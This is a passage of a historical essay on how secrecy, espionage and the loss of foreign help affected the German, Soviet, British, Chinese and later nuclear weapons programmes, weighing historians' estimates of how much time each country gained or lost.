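The British were ahead on theory. In February 1940 two refugees from Nazism, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb would need only pounds of uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most readily, whereas a French estimate the year before had been in tons. A British committee known as MAUD set out the case for a bomb in July 1941 and sent its report to Washington, where the head of the American committee, Lyman Briggs, filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had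 replied. He told Ernest Lawrence what the British had found, and the two men lobbied for a much larger American effort.

The report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much, but the report still helped persuade Washington that the bomb was worth attempting. Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have finished a bomb during the war without British help. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, contradicted himself about the importance of that help. He called it "helpful but not vital", but also wrote that without active British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

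The United States had spent about $15 million on the bomb when Groves took over in September 1942, and it spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years. The total was worth roughly $30 billion in 2016 prices, but equalled only nine days of American war spending. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and because many left quickly, some 500,000 worked on it in all.

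The Manhattan Project spent about two thirds of its money on construction and one third on running the finished facilities. Los Alamos and all other research and development together took about 8%. That share understates the importance of the research, because good physicists cost little to employ but were nearly impossible to find in wartime. Still, a second country with the same scientific knowledge would have to spend most of its money on building and running facilities.

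### Why Germany failed

Germany started before the Americans and kept up with them for three years. In April 1942 a German experimental reactor produced more neutrons than it absorbed, evidence that a self-sustaining reaction was within reach. The Americans reached the same point three months later. Isolation had not yet put Germany visibly behind, despite the error over graphite.

The gap opened when the United States gave its project top priority in September 1942 and Germany lowered the priority of its own. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the German project, later realised that the April result could have supported a case for a huge expansion, but the physicists never made that case. After an accident with their prototype and the loss of priority, they did not achieve a self-sustaining reaction before the war ended.

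Lack of people explains the failure of Germany's bomb project better than lack of money. By Ord's account, Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States did on the Manhattan Project. But soon after Hitler took power in 1933, Germany lost fourteen physicists and chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes, along with half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others had been citing. Many of these scientists then strengthened the British and American projects. Ord considers their departure the main thing that might have defeated the German project even with full political support. Their departure also reduced Germany's scientific exchange, but the Nazi government itself had caused it.

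Isolation also kept the Germans ignorant of their competition. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, examines conversations that the British secretly recorded among ten German nuclear scientists held at Farm Hall, a country house. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first insisted that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms. The group had believed that they were ahead and that the Allies would want to buy their reactor research. As late as February 1945, someone in Germany was sending elementary questions about reactors to a supposed spy in America whose radio station the FBI controlled.

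The Farm Hall evidence has gaps. Only an English translation survives, the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded, and several of them said little, including Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate German research group. Wellerstein notes that the German teams coordinated badly and shared little, so their members may have known different things.

The best explanation for Germany's failure is that its government never committed to a bomb on a large scale. No country built a bomb without such a commitment, and the United States made little progress before its own. A correct measurement of graphite would have given Germany a better reactor, but not the factories it needed. Isolation, however, helps explain why Germany didn't commit. The Americans had the MAUD report, a favourable judgement from outside scientists, while the German government heard only from its own physicists, who were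 cautious. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that what he told Hitler of their views confirmed Hitler's belief that there was little to gain. Ord thinks that Germany would very likely have expanded its project in 1942 if it had known what the Americans were doing.

Even then, a German bomb might have come too late. The Americans needed almost three years from full commitment to their first test. At the same speed, a German project that expanded immediately after the April 1942 experiment would have had a bomb in about February 1945, three months before Germany's surrender. One that expanded in September, when the Americans did, would have finished two months after the surrender. German leaders therefore had only a few months to act on the result.

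Japan offers less evidence. Its project grew quickly to about 100 researchers in 1941, which Ord counts as moderate commitment, but it was short of uranium as well as isolated, so it is unclear whether the shortage or the isolation contributed more to its failure.

### What secrecy could not hide

Soviet physicists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb because censorship had removed familiar names from the journals. Ord dates this to 1940, while Wellerstein dates it to 1942 and credits Georgii Flerov, who noticed that nobody was citing his recent discovery about uranium. The later date seems more likely, at least for Flerov's inference, because American censorship was complete only from the middle of 1940 and missing papers take time to notice.

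The Germans learned nothing from the same silence, although Hahn remarked at Farm Hall that British and American journals had carried no work on fission since January 1940. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have kept its secrets without leaving such a gap.

Hiroshima revealed much more, because it showed other governments that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares a government considering a bomb before then to a bidder in an auction where every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything, since it could spend a fortune and end up with no weapon. Michael Gordin, a historian of the Soviet bomb, told the Carnegie Council in 2010 that even the Americans had treated feasibility as an open question until about 1943. The United States could not use the bomb without showing everyone that one could be built.

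Six days after Hiroshima, the American government also released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project. Groves had commissioned it because he expected scientists to talk once the war was over, and he wanted to make clear what they could discuss and what they would go to prison for revealing. By Gordin's account, the report could include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out in one to two years. If Groves's staff judged this correctly, withholding any one fact in the report would have gained the United States two years at most. The editors also removed a sensitive sentence between the first and second releases, which was a mistake because Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the subject was important.

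### The Soviet project's three starts

Gordin describes the Soviet project as starting three times, in 1940, 1943 and 1945. The first drew on strong physics but ended when Germany invaded in 1941 and uranium research became a low priority. The second had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, led by the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The third began after Hiroshima, when Stalin immediately ordered a crash programme. Kurchatov could have anything he asked for, according to a review of the historian David Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books.

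Leaks helped Soviet scientists far more than those of any other isolated project. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Because Briggs had filed his copy away, Moscow may have read the British findings slightly before most American scientists did. The historian John Earl Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that, some months after the leak, Moscow ordered its New York intelligence station to make the bomb a leading priority. In March 1943 spies reported that reactors could use natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Sources at Los Alamos supplied details of the bomb's design in 1945.

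Ord estimates that important ideas leaked from the British and American projects between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The MAUD report leaked after two months. News of plutonium leaked about two years after Berkeley scientists first isolated it and almost three years after Turner proposed using it.

Few people in the Soviet project saw any of this American material. In Gordin's account, Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge, allowed only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies to read it, and made each sign for it. Most of the staff had to rely on the Smyth Report, which the Soviet government translated and distributed widely.

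On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan, four years after Hiroshima.

### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and two years. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, estimates "a year or two". Ord gives the same range as the common view and cites the historian Richard Rhodes for the upper end. Bostrom relied on Holloway for a similar figure, though the Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports Holloway's own view less precisely, as months or even years. Kurchatov wrote during the project that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research". Gordin gives no figure in his talk, but thinks espionage mattered less than people suppose because so much of what the Soviets needed was in print.

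None of these is a measurement, and historians are still finding spies. For decades, historians linked the speed of the Soviet project to three agents inside the Manhattan Project. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported a fourth, Oscar Seborer, an engineer who had worked at Los Alamos.

Rhodes's two-year estimate rests mainly on plutonium. Soviet scientists learned of its value from spies in March 1943, and would otherwise have had to wait for the Smyth Report in August 1945. But in 1943 the Soviet project had about 50 staff and far too little uranium for a full-scale reactor of the American kind, so it could use the time for research and planning but not to build the plant. Knowing about plutonium nearly two and a half years early therefore probably saved the project less time than that.

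It is similarly hard to tell how much time the stolen design saved, because espionage could bring the test forward only while research was holding the project up. Suppose Soviet designers would have needed two more years without the design, but the country could not have produced enough plutonium before 1949 anyway. The theft would then have saved only whatever time the designers would still have needed once the plutonium was ready, and nobody knows when they would have finished.

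### Uranium, factories and Stalin

Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that a lack of uranium and weak industry slowed the Soviet project most. Groves had set up a trust that controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, mainly from the Belgian Congo. (Ord's figure is about 90% of high-grade ore.) The Soviet Union had few known deposits, and the war had wrecked its economy. Kurchatov estimated that uranium Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. The lower estimates of the time saved by all Soviet atomic espionage are also about a year.

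The uranium monopoly could only delay the Soviets, because uranium is fairly common in low-grade ore and few people had looked for it before 1939. Soviet geologists searched the country and found deposits in Central Asia, where the government made prisoners mine them. More uranium came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Stalin also took industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Gordin concludes that this commitment overcame obstacles that would have delayed a normal peacetime economy much longer.

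A comparison with the American project supports the view that construction held back the Soviet bomb more than lack of knowledge did. The Americans took just under three years from full commitment to their first test, without knowing at the start that a bomb was possible. The Soviets took four years, even though they knew a bomb was possible and had the Smyth Report and excellent spies. Their advantage in knowledge did not make up for their weaker industry and shortage of uranium. The comparison is rough, because the Americans had done years of research before 1942 and the Soviets had done some before 1945.

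American officials had expected the Soviet bomb to take longer. In 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Szilard told Congress they would need six years, and in 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*, an article published by the agency, records that American intelligence analysts predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, and largely kept to this forecast until the Soviet test.

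The physicists' forecast was more accurate than Groves's, although he knew more. He was right about what would slow the Soviets down, and he knew about the uranium monopoly, which he could not mention in public. Gordin thinks Groves's mistake was to judge the Soviet economy by what it could do in ordinary circumstances. Groves also knew that spies had penetrated his project, but he seems to have left them out of his forecast.

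## Britain after 1946 and China after 1960: partners cut off midway

Unlike wartime Germany or the Soviet Union, Britain and China each had a foreign partner that willingly shared nuclear knowledge, then stopped before that country had a bomb. The United States ended most exchange with Britain in 1946, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help from China in stages during 1959 and 1960. Both countries still tested an atomic bomb and later a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that draws energy from fusing light atoms. These cases are the closest historical test of what happens when a government ends an exchange that foreign scientists have used for years.

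### What the British brought home

The British and American atomic bomb projects merged under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. British scientists worked on uranium enrichment in New York and Berkeley, ran a reactor laboratory in Montreal with the Canadians, and joined the bomb designers at Los Alamos. But the Americans never let them into the factories that produced plutonium, which Britain later chose for its own first bomb. The British scientists went home knowing more about the weapon than about the plants needed to make its material.

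William Penney, a mathematician, was the most important of them for the British bomb. According to *First Waltz*, a 2014 paper on the engineering of the British bomb, he worked at Los Alamos from June 1944, witnessed the Nagasaki explosion and advised the Americans on their Pacific tests of July 1946. When he took charge of bomb design in Britain, he had the formal knowledge and tacit know-how to teach a new team. Most of his wartime colleagues had moved on to other work, though a few, including the theoretical physicist Klaus Fuchs, were at Harwell, the new British atomic research establishment.

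The Americans were losing tacit knowledge as well. When David Lilienthal became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, he found one usable bomb and few people who could assemble another. Full exchange in 1947 would therefore have given Britain less practical help than in 1945.

### What the McMahon Act stopped

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, transferred the American nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Groves opposed it, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak. While Congress was debating the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked in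 Montreal. The bill's section headed "Dissemination of Information" soon became "Control of Information", as Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It prohibited Americans from passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information. The maximum penalty was death. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

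Some exchange survived under an informal agreement that Britain and the United States reached in January 1948, known as the modus vivendi. Britain gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the Americans have more of the uranium from the Congo, in return for limited technical information. The Americans disagreed among themselves about how much to share, especially on plutonium production. After the Soviet test of 1949 the British pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons, but Fuchs's exposure as a Soviet spy in February 1950 ended the talks.

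### The British path to two bombs

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1943 | Quebec Agreement merges the British and American projects |
| December 1945 | British ministers approve a reactor to make plutonium |
| August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| January 1947 | Ministers secretly decide to build an atomic bomb |
| January 1948 | Modus vivendi restores limited exchange |
| October 1950 | First plutonium-producing reactor starts up at Windscale |
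| October 1952 | First atomic test, off Western Australia |
| July 1954 | Cabinet decides to build a hydrogen bomb |
| May–June 1957 | First thermonuclear tests fall short |
| November 1957 | First successful hydrogen bomb test |
| July 1958 | Mutual Defence Agreement restores exchange |

Penney's team set out to build a version of the Nagasaki bomb, but they did not know enough to copy it and wanted to improve on it anyway. According to *First Waltz*, their bomb was more efficient, safer to load and easier to store than the American weapons of late 1946. But those weapons were almost six years old when Britain tested its bomb, and the Americans tested their first hydrogen bomb a month later.

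Turning the tested device into a reliable weapon took longer. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, before it had the aircraft to carry them. It did not drop a live one until October 1956, a year in which Britain had only 14 bombs. British scientists had come home with a good understanding of the bomb but little experience of manufacturing it in quantity, and engineers had to improve their production designs at great expense.

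The approach to the hydrogen bomb that the British brought home from Los Alamos did not work. Two British scientists had attended a conference on the bomb there in April 1946, and James Chadwick, the head of the wartime British mission, wrote a secret report on it the following month. The Americans discovered the problem and abandoned the approach only after exchange had ended, so the British were left with it.

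In 1954 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, told him that Britain thought it knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. Penney was less confident, and at the start of 1956, about 18 months after the cabinet decided to build the bomb, his designers were still unsure of its basic arrangement. They did not settle on the design that led to the later devices until that April, helped by clues in the fallout from Soviet tests. The first thermonuclear tests, in May and June 1957, gave much smaller explosions than Britain wanted, but a revised device worked in November.

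### Comparing work again in 1958

Exchange resumed mainly for political reasons. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and American leaders worried that they were falling behind in missiles. Brown describes how the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, used the launch to propose that the two countries pool their efforts. President Eisenhower agreed in principle later that month, before Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. The test made it easier to argue that Britain had something to offer. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958, after Congress amended the McMahon Act.

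British and American weapons scientists met in Washington that August and described their designs to each other. The British found that they had independently reached the same basic solution as the Americans, and some of their work impressed their hosts. Macmillan wrote in his diary that in some respects Britain was as advanced as the United States, or more so, but he was not a neutral judge because he had a strong interest in the agreement's success.

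The Americans were clearly ahead in turning designs into weapons for regular service. They had tested far more devices and had a wide range of weapons in production. Britain soon gave up its own hydrogen bomb designs and manufactured an adapted American one. British scientists had worked out the physics despite isolation, but isolation had left the country with fewer tests and less manufacturing experience.

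### How much time Britain lost

Neither Brown nor *First Waltz* estimates how much sooner Britain would have had a bomb without the McMahon Act. That depends on what the Americans would have shared. Britain could have been a nuclear power by the late 1940s if they had handed over finished bombs, but if they had shared only information, the British would still have had to build the reactors and chemical plants.

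Even a finished bomb design would have brought the British test forward by less than two years. The first Windscale reactor started up in October 1950, two years before the test, and the British then needed time to produce plutonium and separate it from the used fuel. American help with the plants could have saved more time, because British knowledge was weakest there, but nobody knows how long Britain took to work out what the Americans could have told it.

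Britain's shortage of money and people probably slowed it at least as much as the cutoff did. Britain took five years and nine months to get from the formal decision to its first test. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, although its economy was in worse condition and it had only stolen documents to work from, while Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Stalin gave his scientists whatever they asked for, whereas British project leaders struggled to get Treasury approval for competitive salaries. Cherwell attributed Britain's slower progress to the way the government had organised the project.

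The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case of lost knowledge. The British spent the first part of the project working out a principle that the Americans already knew, so information alone could have saved much of the time between the decision to build the bomb in July 1954 and the settled design of April 1956. That suggests the cutoff delayed Britain by up to about 21 months, plus a few more months for the disappointing tests of 1957. The estimate holds only if other preparations, such as building a test base in the Pacific, would have kept up with the faster design work.

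### What the Soviet Union gave China

China started with much less than Britain. In January 1955, when its leaders approved a nuclear weapons programme, Premier Zhou Enlai told a government meeting that China had previously had no foundation in the field. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants to reconstruct what the Soviet Union then supplied.

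Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted Mao Zedong's political support against rivals at home. In October 1954 he offered help with a small research reactor, but not with weapons. In October 1957, after Mao had backed Khrushchev against an attempt to remove him, the Soviet government agreed to help China build atomic bombs and missiles. (Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* dates a secret exchange of Chinese uranium for Soviet nuclear technology to 1951, which is hard to reconcile with Shen and Xia's account that Stalin refused to share nuclear secrets.)

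The two countries eventually signed six agreements covering almost every stage of a nuclear weapons industry, from uranium mining to testing. The help included:

- **People.** Russian sources put the number of Soviet nuclear specialists sent to China at 640. A former Chinese vice-minister recalled more than 1,000 in his ministry alone.
- **Training.** About 260 Chinese learned nuclear engineering and design in China or the Soviet Union. Chinese physicists also worked at Dubna, an international research institute near Moscow that opened in 1956, with China paying a fifth of the cost.
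- **Equipment.** A Soviet-designed research reactor and a cyclotron were running near Beijing by 1958. Soviet factories also supplied equipment for industrial plants, including one at Lanzhou to enrich uranium.
- **Designs and documents.** Soviet engineers chose sites, drew up the main plant designs and taught Chinese staff to use them. In 1958 Soviet weapons scientists lectured in China on how an atomic bomb works.

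At Dubna, the theoretical physicist Zhou Guangzhao particularly valued the unrestrained debate and how quickly the laboratory absorbed new results from around the world. In Beijing, a Soviet team led by Evgeny Vorobyev trained staff at the Institute of Physics. Shen and Xia write that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived in May 1957 and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The 6,000 must include many technicians and other staff, since no country could train that many physicists in two and a half years.

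A Chinese missile report of October 1956 gives a rare estimate of how much time this kind of aid could save. The Soviet Union was then offering only training, and Chinese officials estimated that China would need at least seven or eight years before it could begin missile research and production. Moscow later sent sample missiles, manuals and instructors, and China launched its first short-range ballistic missile in November 1960, four years after the report. The officials wanted more Soviet help, so they had a reason to exaggerate the time needed without it.

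### What Moscow held back

The Soviet government never shared its best weapons technology. Its specialists could discuss only an atomic bomb designed in 1951, and each could lecture only on the part he had worked on. Some feared punishment for revealing secrets and told the Chinese only what was already in newspapers. Moscow also refused to help with nuclear submarines, and the missiles it supplied were often older models. Shen and Xia cite a study by Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng which found that the Soviets transferred advanced technology for the research reactor but not for uranium enrichment.

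The most famous item withheld was a teaching model of an atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had promised in 1957 along with technical documents. It sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about six months while officials waited for an order to send it. By then relations had worsened. In 1958 China had shelled an island held by Taiwan without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was suspending delivery to avoid disrupting talks on a nuclear test ban.

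Other help continued for a while, but more slowly and with tighter restrictions on the specialists. Between June and August 1960 Moscow recalled all the specialists working on the nuclear programme. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear industrial projects. By September 1960 only nine were complete, and nine had to shut down entirely because Soviet equipment and materials had not arrived. Sixteen had complete or nearly complete mechanical designs. Chinese engineers who had not yet mastered the key technology often had to start over.

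### China's path after the withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1954 | Khrushchev offers a research reactor |
| January 1955 | Chinese leaders approve a nuclear weapons programme |
| October 1957 | Soviet Union agrees to help with atomic bombs and missiles |
| June 1959 | Soviet Union suspends delivery of the model bomb |
| June–August 1960 | Soviet nuclear specialists leave |
| January 1964 | Lanzhou plant produces its first weapons-grade uranium |
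| October 1964 | First atomic test |
| June 1967 | First hydrogen bomb test |

China could continue after the Soviet withdrawal partly because some of its leading scientists had trained abroad before Soviet help began. According to the Nuclear Museum, Mao encouraged Chinese scientists in Europe and the United States to come home. Qian Sanqiang, who ran the main nuclear research institute, had spent more than a decade in Paris with Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie before returning in 1948. Qian Xuesen, the first head of missile research, had trained in the United States. Deng Jiaxian, who led theoretical work on the atomic bomb, had earned his doctorate there in 1950. Wang Ganchang, another senior physicist in the weapons programme, had studied in Berlin and was deputy director at Dubna until shortly before the withdrawal.

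These scientists could train others, so the programme did not depend on foreign study for long. Yu Min, who led much of the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb, had never studied abroad.

China also had fewer choices to make. Three countries had already shown that atomic bombs could be built, and Soviet engineers had shown China what a complete nuclear industry consisted of. China's leaders concentrated their resources by putting enriched uranium ahead of plutonium. The essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* dates that decision to April 1960 and attributes it mainly to slow progress in building the plutonium plant.

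China tested a hydrogen bomb two years and eight months after its first atomic test, compared with about five years for Britain, six for the Soviet Union and seven for the United States. Soviet help cannot explain much of this speed, because the Soviet specialists had left before China began serious theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb at the end of 1960. But that work began almost four years before China's first atomic test, so counting from the test makes the programme look faster than it was. China also knew that three countries had already succeeded, whereas the Americans had spent years finding out whether such a bomb was possible.

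### How long the withdrawal delayed China

Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China's progress considerably and postponed its first test, but they do not say by how much. They argue more firmly that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 if it had never received Soviet aid. China had already received most of the benefit of exchange by 1960, so the withdrawal could deprive it only of the rest.

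The end of Soviet help probably delayed China's production of bomb material by no more than about two and a half years. In a letter of June 1959, the Soviet government said that China would need at least two more years to produce the material, so the model and its documents were not yet urgent. On that schedule China would have had the material in mid-1961 at the earliest, but the Lanzhou plant delivered it in January 1964. The actual delay may have been shorter, because the Soviet estimate was a minimum and came from a government trying to make its decision look harmless.

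The formula for lost research time gives a similar range. China worked without Soviet specialists for about four years and two months before its first test. It lost about 1.3 years if its research speed under isolation, p, was 0.7, and about 2.1 years if p was 0.5. Nobody has measured p for China, and the calculation treats all the remaining work as research, although much of it was construction.

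Some of this delay would have happened anyway. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise at high speed, disrupted the whole economy and contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. The withdrawal itself probably delayed China by one to two years, though the delay could have been as short as a few months or as long as two and a half years. Losing the same help in 1955 would have delayed China much longer, because it then had neither the plant designs nor enough trained people.

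### Did being cut off speed the work up?

Participants in both countries later claimed that losing their partner had helped. Sir Leonard Owen, an engineer on the British project, is quoted in the UK Defence Journal as regarding the McMahon Act as probably one of the best things to have happened to the project. The argument is that isolation forces a government to commit itself and scientists to think for themselves.

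The dates give little support to the idea that the American cutoff sped up Britain's bomb program. The British government began planning for plutonium production in September 1945 and approved a reactor that December, eight months before Truman signed the McMahon Act. Cherwell had warned Churchill as early as 1941 against depending on the Americans for a bomb. The Act probably strengthened the case for a British bomb, since Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told a secret meeting in January 1947 that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. But the British kept trying to restore exchange for the next 11 years, which they would be unlikely to have done if they thought isolation was speeding up their work.

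However, isolation may have kept a separate British programme alive. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he doubted that Britain needed to make its own bombs and thought it might be enough to know how, but Cherwell persuaded him to continue. Churchill might have decided differently if the Americans had offered a reliable supply of bombs. Britain's readiness to adopt an American hydrogen bomb design after 1958 also suggests that closer cooperation would have reduced its independent work.

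The case is stronger for China, where the government changed its behaviour within weeks of the Soviet letter of June 1959. In July Zhou announced that China would build the bomb by its own efforts. He told the nuclear ministry to cut less urgent programmes and asked every part of the economy to support the remaining work. The project was code-named 596, after the year and month of the letter. But Mao had already committed China to a bomb in 1955, saying the country could succeed with or without Soviet help. In November 1959 Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of weapons research, still wanted foreign aid where possible.

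China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, was roughly on schedule. It looks early because Zhou spoke of taking eight years to develop the bomb and the test came after a little over five, but the ministry's detailed plan was to master the technology in five years and have bombs in stock in eight. Greater commitment may have helped China keep to that plan while the country was recovering from famine, but there is no good evidence that it made up for all the time lost when the Soviet specialists left.

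## Nuclear programmes since 1970 that were denied foreign help

Britain and China each lost a foreign partner partway through their programmes, but many countries that set out to build a bomb after 1970 struggled to find one at all. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year, and exporting governments tried, weakly at first, to keep sensitive equipment and training from countries that might use them for weapons. If isolation slows laboratories, these controls should have delayed later programmes. Those programmes did take longer, but scholars disagree about whether the controls were the reason.

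### Copying a bomb still means reinventing it

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave the main reason to expect denying help would work. Building a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which mostly cannot be learned from documents, so each new programme has to reinvent part of what earlier ones learned, even if it has their drawings. There is no reason in principle why recreating a skill should be easier than creating it was.

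Much of the evidence in the version of the argument that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* concerns how badly able physicists underestimated the job. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, asked for 70 people and had to justify asking for so many, but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs had not much reduced the experimental work. British planners in 1944 expected a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

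The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the Nagasaki bomb, and both took longer than the Americans had taken to develop it. The table below lists MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for nine programmes. The last column shows the time between the two dates. For Israel and South Africa, the second date is that of a first weapon, not a test.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Years to atomic bomb |
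|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | about 9 |
| Israel | about 1957 (uncertain) | about 1968 (uncertain) | unclear | about 11 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | none | about 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | none | 8 |
| Pakistan | about 1974 (uncertain) | unknown | none | unknown |

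No later country matched the American time, as the argument would lead us to expect. But the dates cover producing fissile material as well as designing the bomb, so we cannot tell from them whether a country lacked skill or had slow factories or a half-hearted government. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb. They also concede that every country's first test seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the missing skill were very hard to recreate. Some of their testimony about the importance of skill came from American weapons designers, who had an interest in stressing it because they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests.

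Tacit knowledge also seems to matter less once a country has its first bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made that step faster than the Americans had.

### Three physicists and a paper design

An American experiment in the 1960s suggested that designing a bomb, at least, was not much of an obstacle. In the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists without access to secrets could produce a credible design. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory chose three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them that the device, if built, would have exploded with roughly the force of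 the Hiroshima bomb.

This puts a rough limit on how much time a country loses by having no foreign design to copy. A small, well-trained group could produce its own design in about three years, and the country would lose no time if its factories took longer than that to produce the fissile material.

But the physicists had produced only a paper design. Nobody made the material, manufactured the parts or put them together, and practical work of this kind had pushed up staff numbers in the American, Soviet and British programmes. The official verdict was a judgement by experts, since there was nothing to test. The three physicists also had help that an isolated laboratory lacks. When they wanted to run a test, they could describe it in writing, and experienced bomb designers would calculate the result and send it back. This gave them reliable answers and spared them much of the experimental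 work.

### Does foreign help get countries to the bomb?

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig looked for the effect of foreign help in data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted twelve countries as having received "sensitive" assistance, meaning that a capable state had helped the country design or build a nuclear weapon, supplied it with a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant that could make such material. He did not count scientific exchanges or research reactors.

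Kroenig then estimated how much this assistance raised a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in any given year. After he adjusted for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other differences, the chance was about 8.1 times as high for recipients as for other countries. Most of the 156 countries never tried to build a bomb, so the comparison among the 18 that had weapons programmes is more useful. In that group, assistance made the chance about 4.4 times as high.

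The estimate is very imprecise because only nine countries acquired the bomb in this period and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The standard error Kroenig reports implies a 95% range of about 1.1 to 17 times. His yes-or-no measure also treats very different cases alike. Egypt counts as a recipient because of French help in 1980, although Kroenig also uses it as an example of a country that never found a substantial supplier. The Soviet Union and Britain count as unassisted, although Soviet spies had stolen the American design and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

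Suppliers might also have chosen to help countries that were likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and found an even larger effect. But he could match countries only on factors he had measured, which did not include suppliers' private opinions of their clients.

Even if the 4.4 is right, it is hard to convert into years. If an unassisted programme had a 5% chance of success each year, it would take 20 years on average, and multiplying that chance by 4.4 would cut the average to about four and a half years. But a real programme's chance is not the same every year, because a country that has just started building its plants cannot finish that year. The assistance Kroenig studied also included entire plants, so his result is weak evidence of how much information alone helps.

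Peaceful exchange may also help weapons programmes. *Spreading Temptation*, an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, finds that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. *Supply to Deny* argues that such findings draw attention away from the ways nuclear supply has supported nonproliferation.

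Exchange can weaken a programme by giving its scientists a chance to emigrate. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes how Yugoslavia sent many young scientists and engineers to leading Western laboratories. Thousands of technical professionals then emigrated, including several important members of the original nuclear team. Some of those who stayed used their foreign connections to oppose President Tito's plans for a bomb, so it might have helped Tito to stop scientists and engineers from going abroad.

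Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, argued in 2005 that states without the tacit knowledge gained from running a weapons programme will struggle even if they receive help, according to Kroenig's summary. Montgomery later argued that help can impede a programme. In Libya, foreign help achieved almost nothing. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold the country the parts for an industrial-scale enrichment plant and gave it blueprints for a bomb. When international inspectors came to remove the equipment, they found much of it still in its packing crates.

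### Countries that no longer needed help

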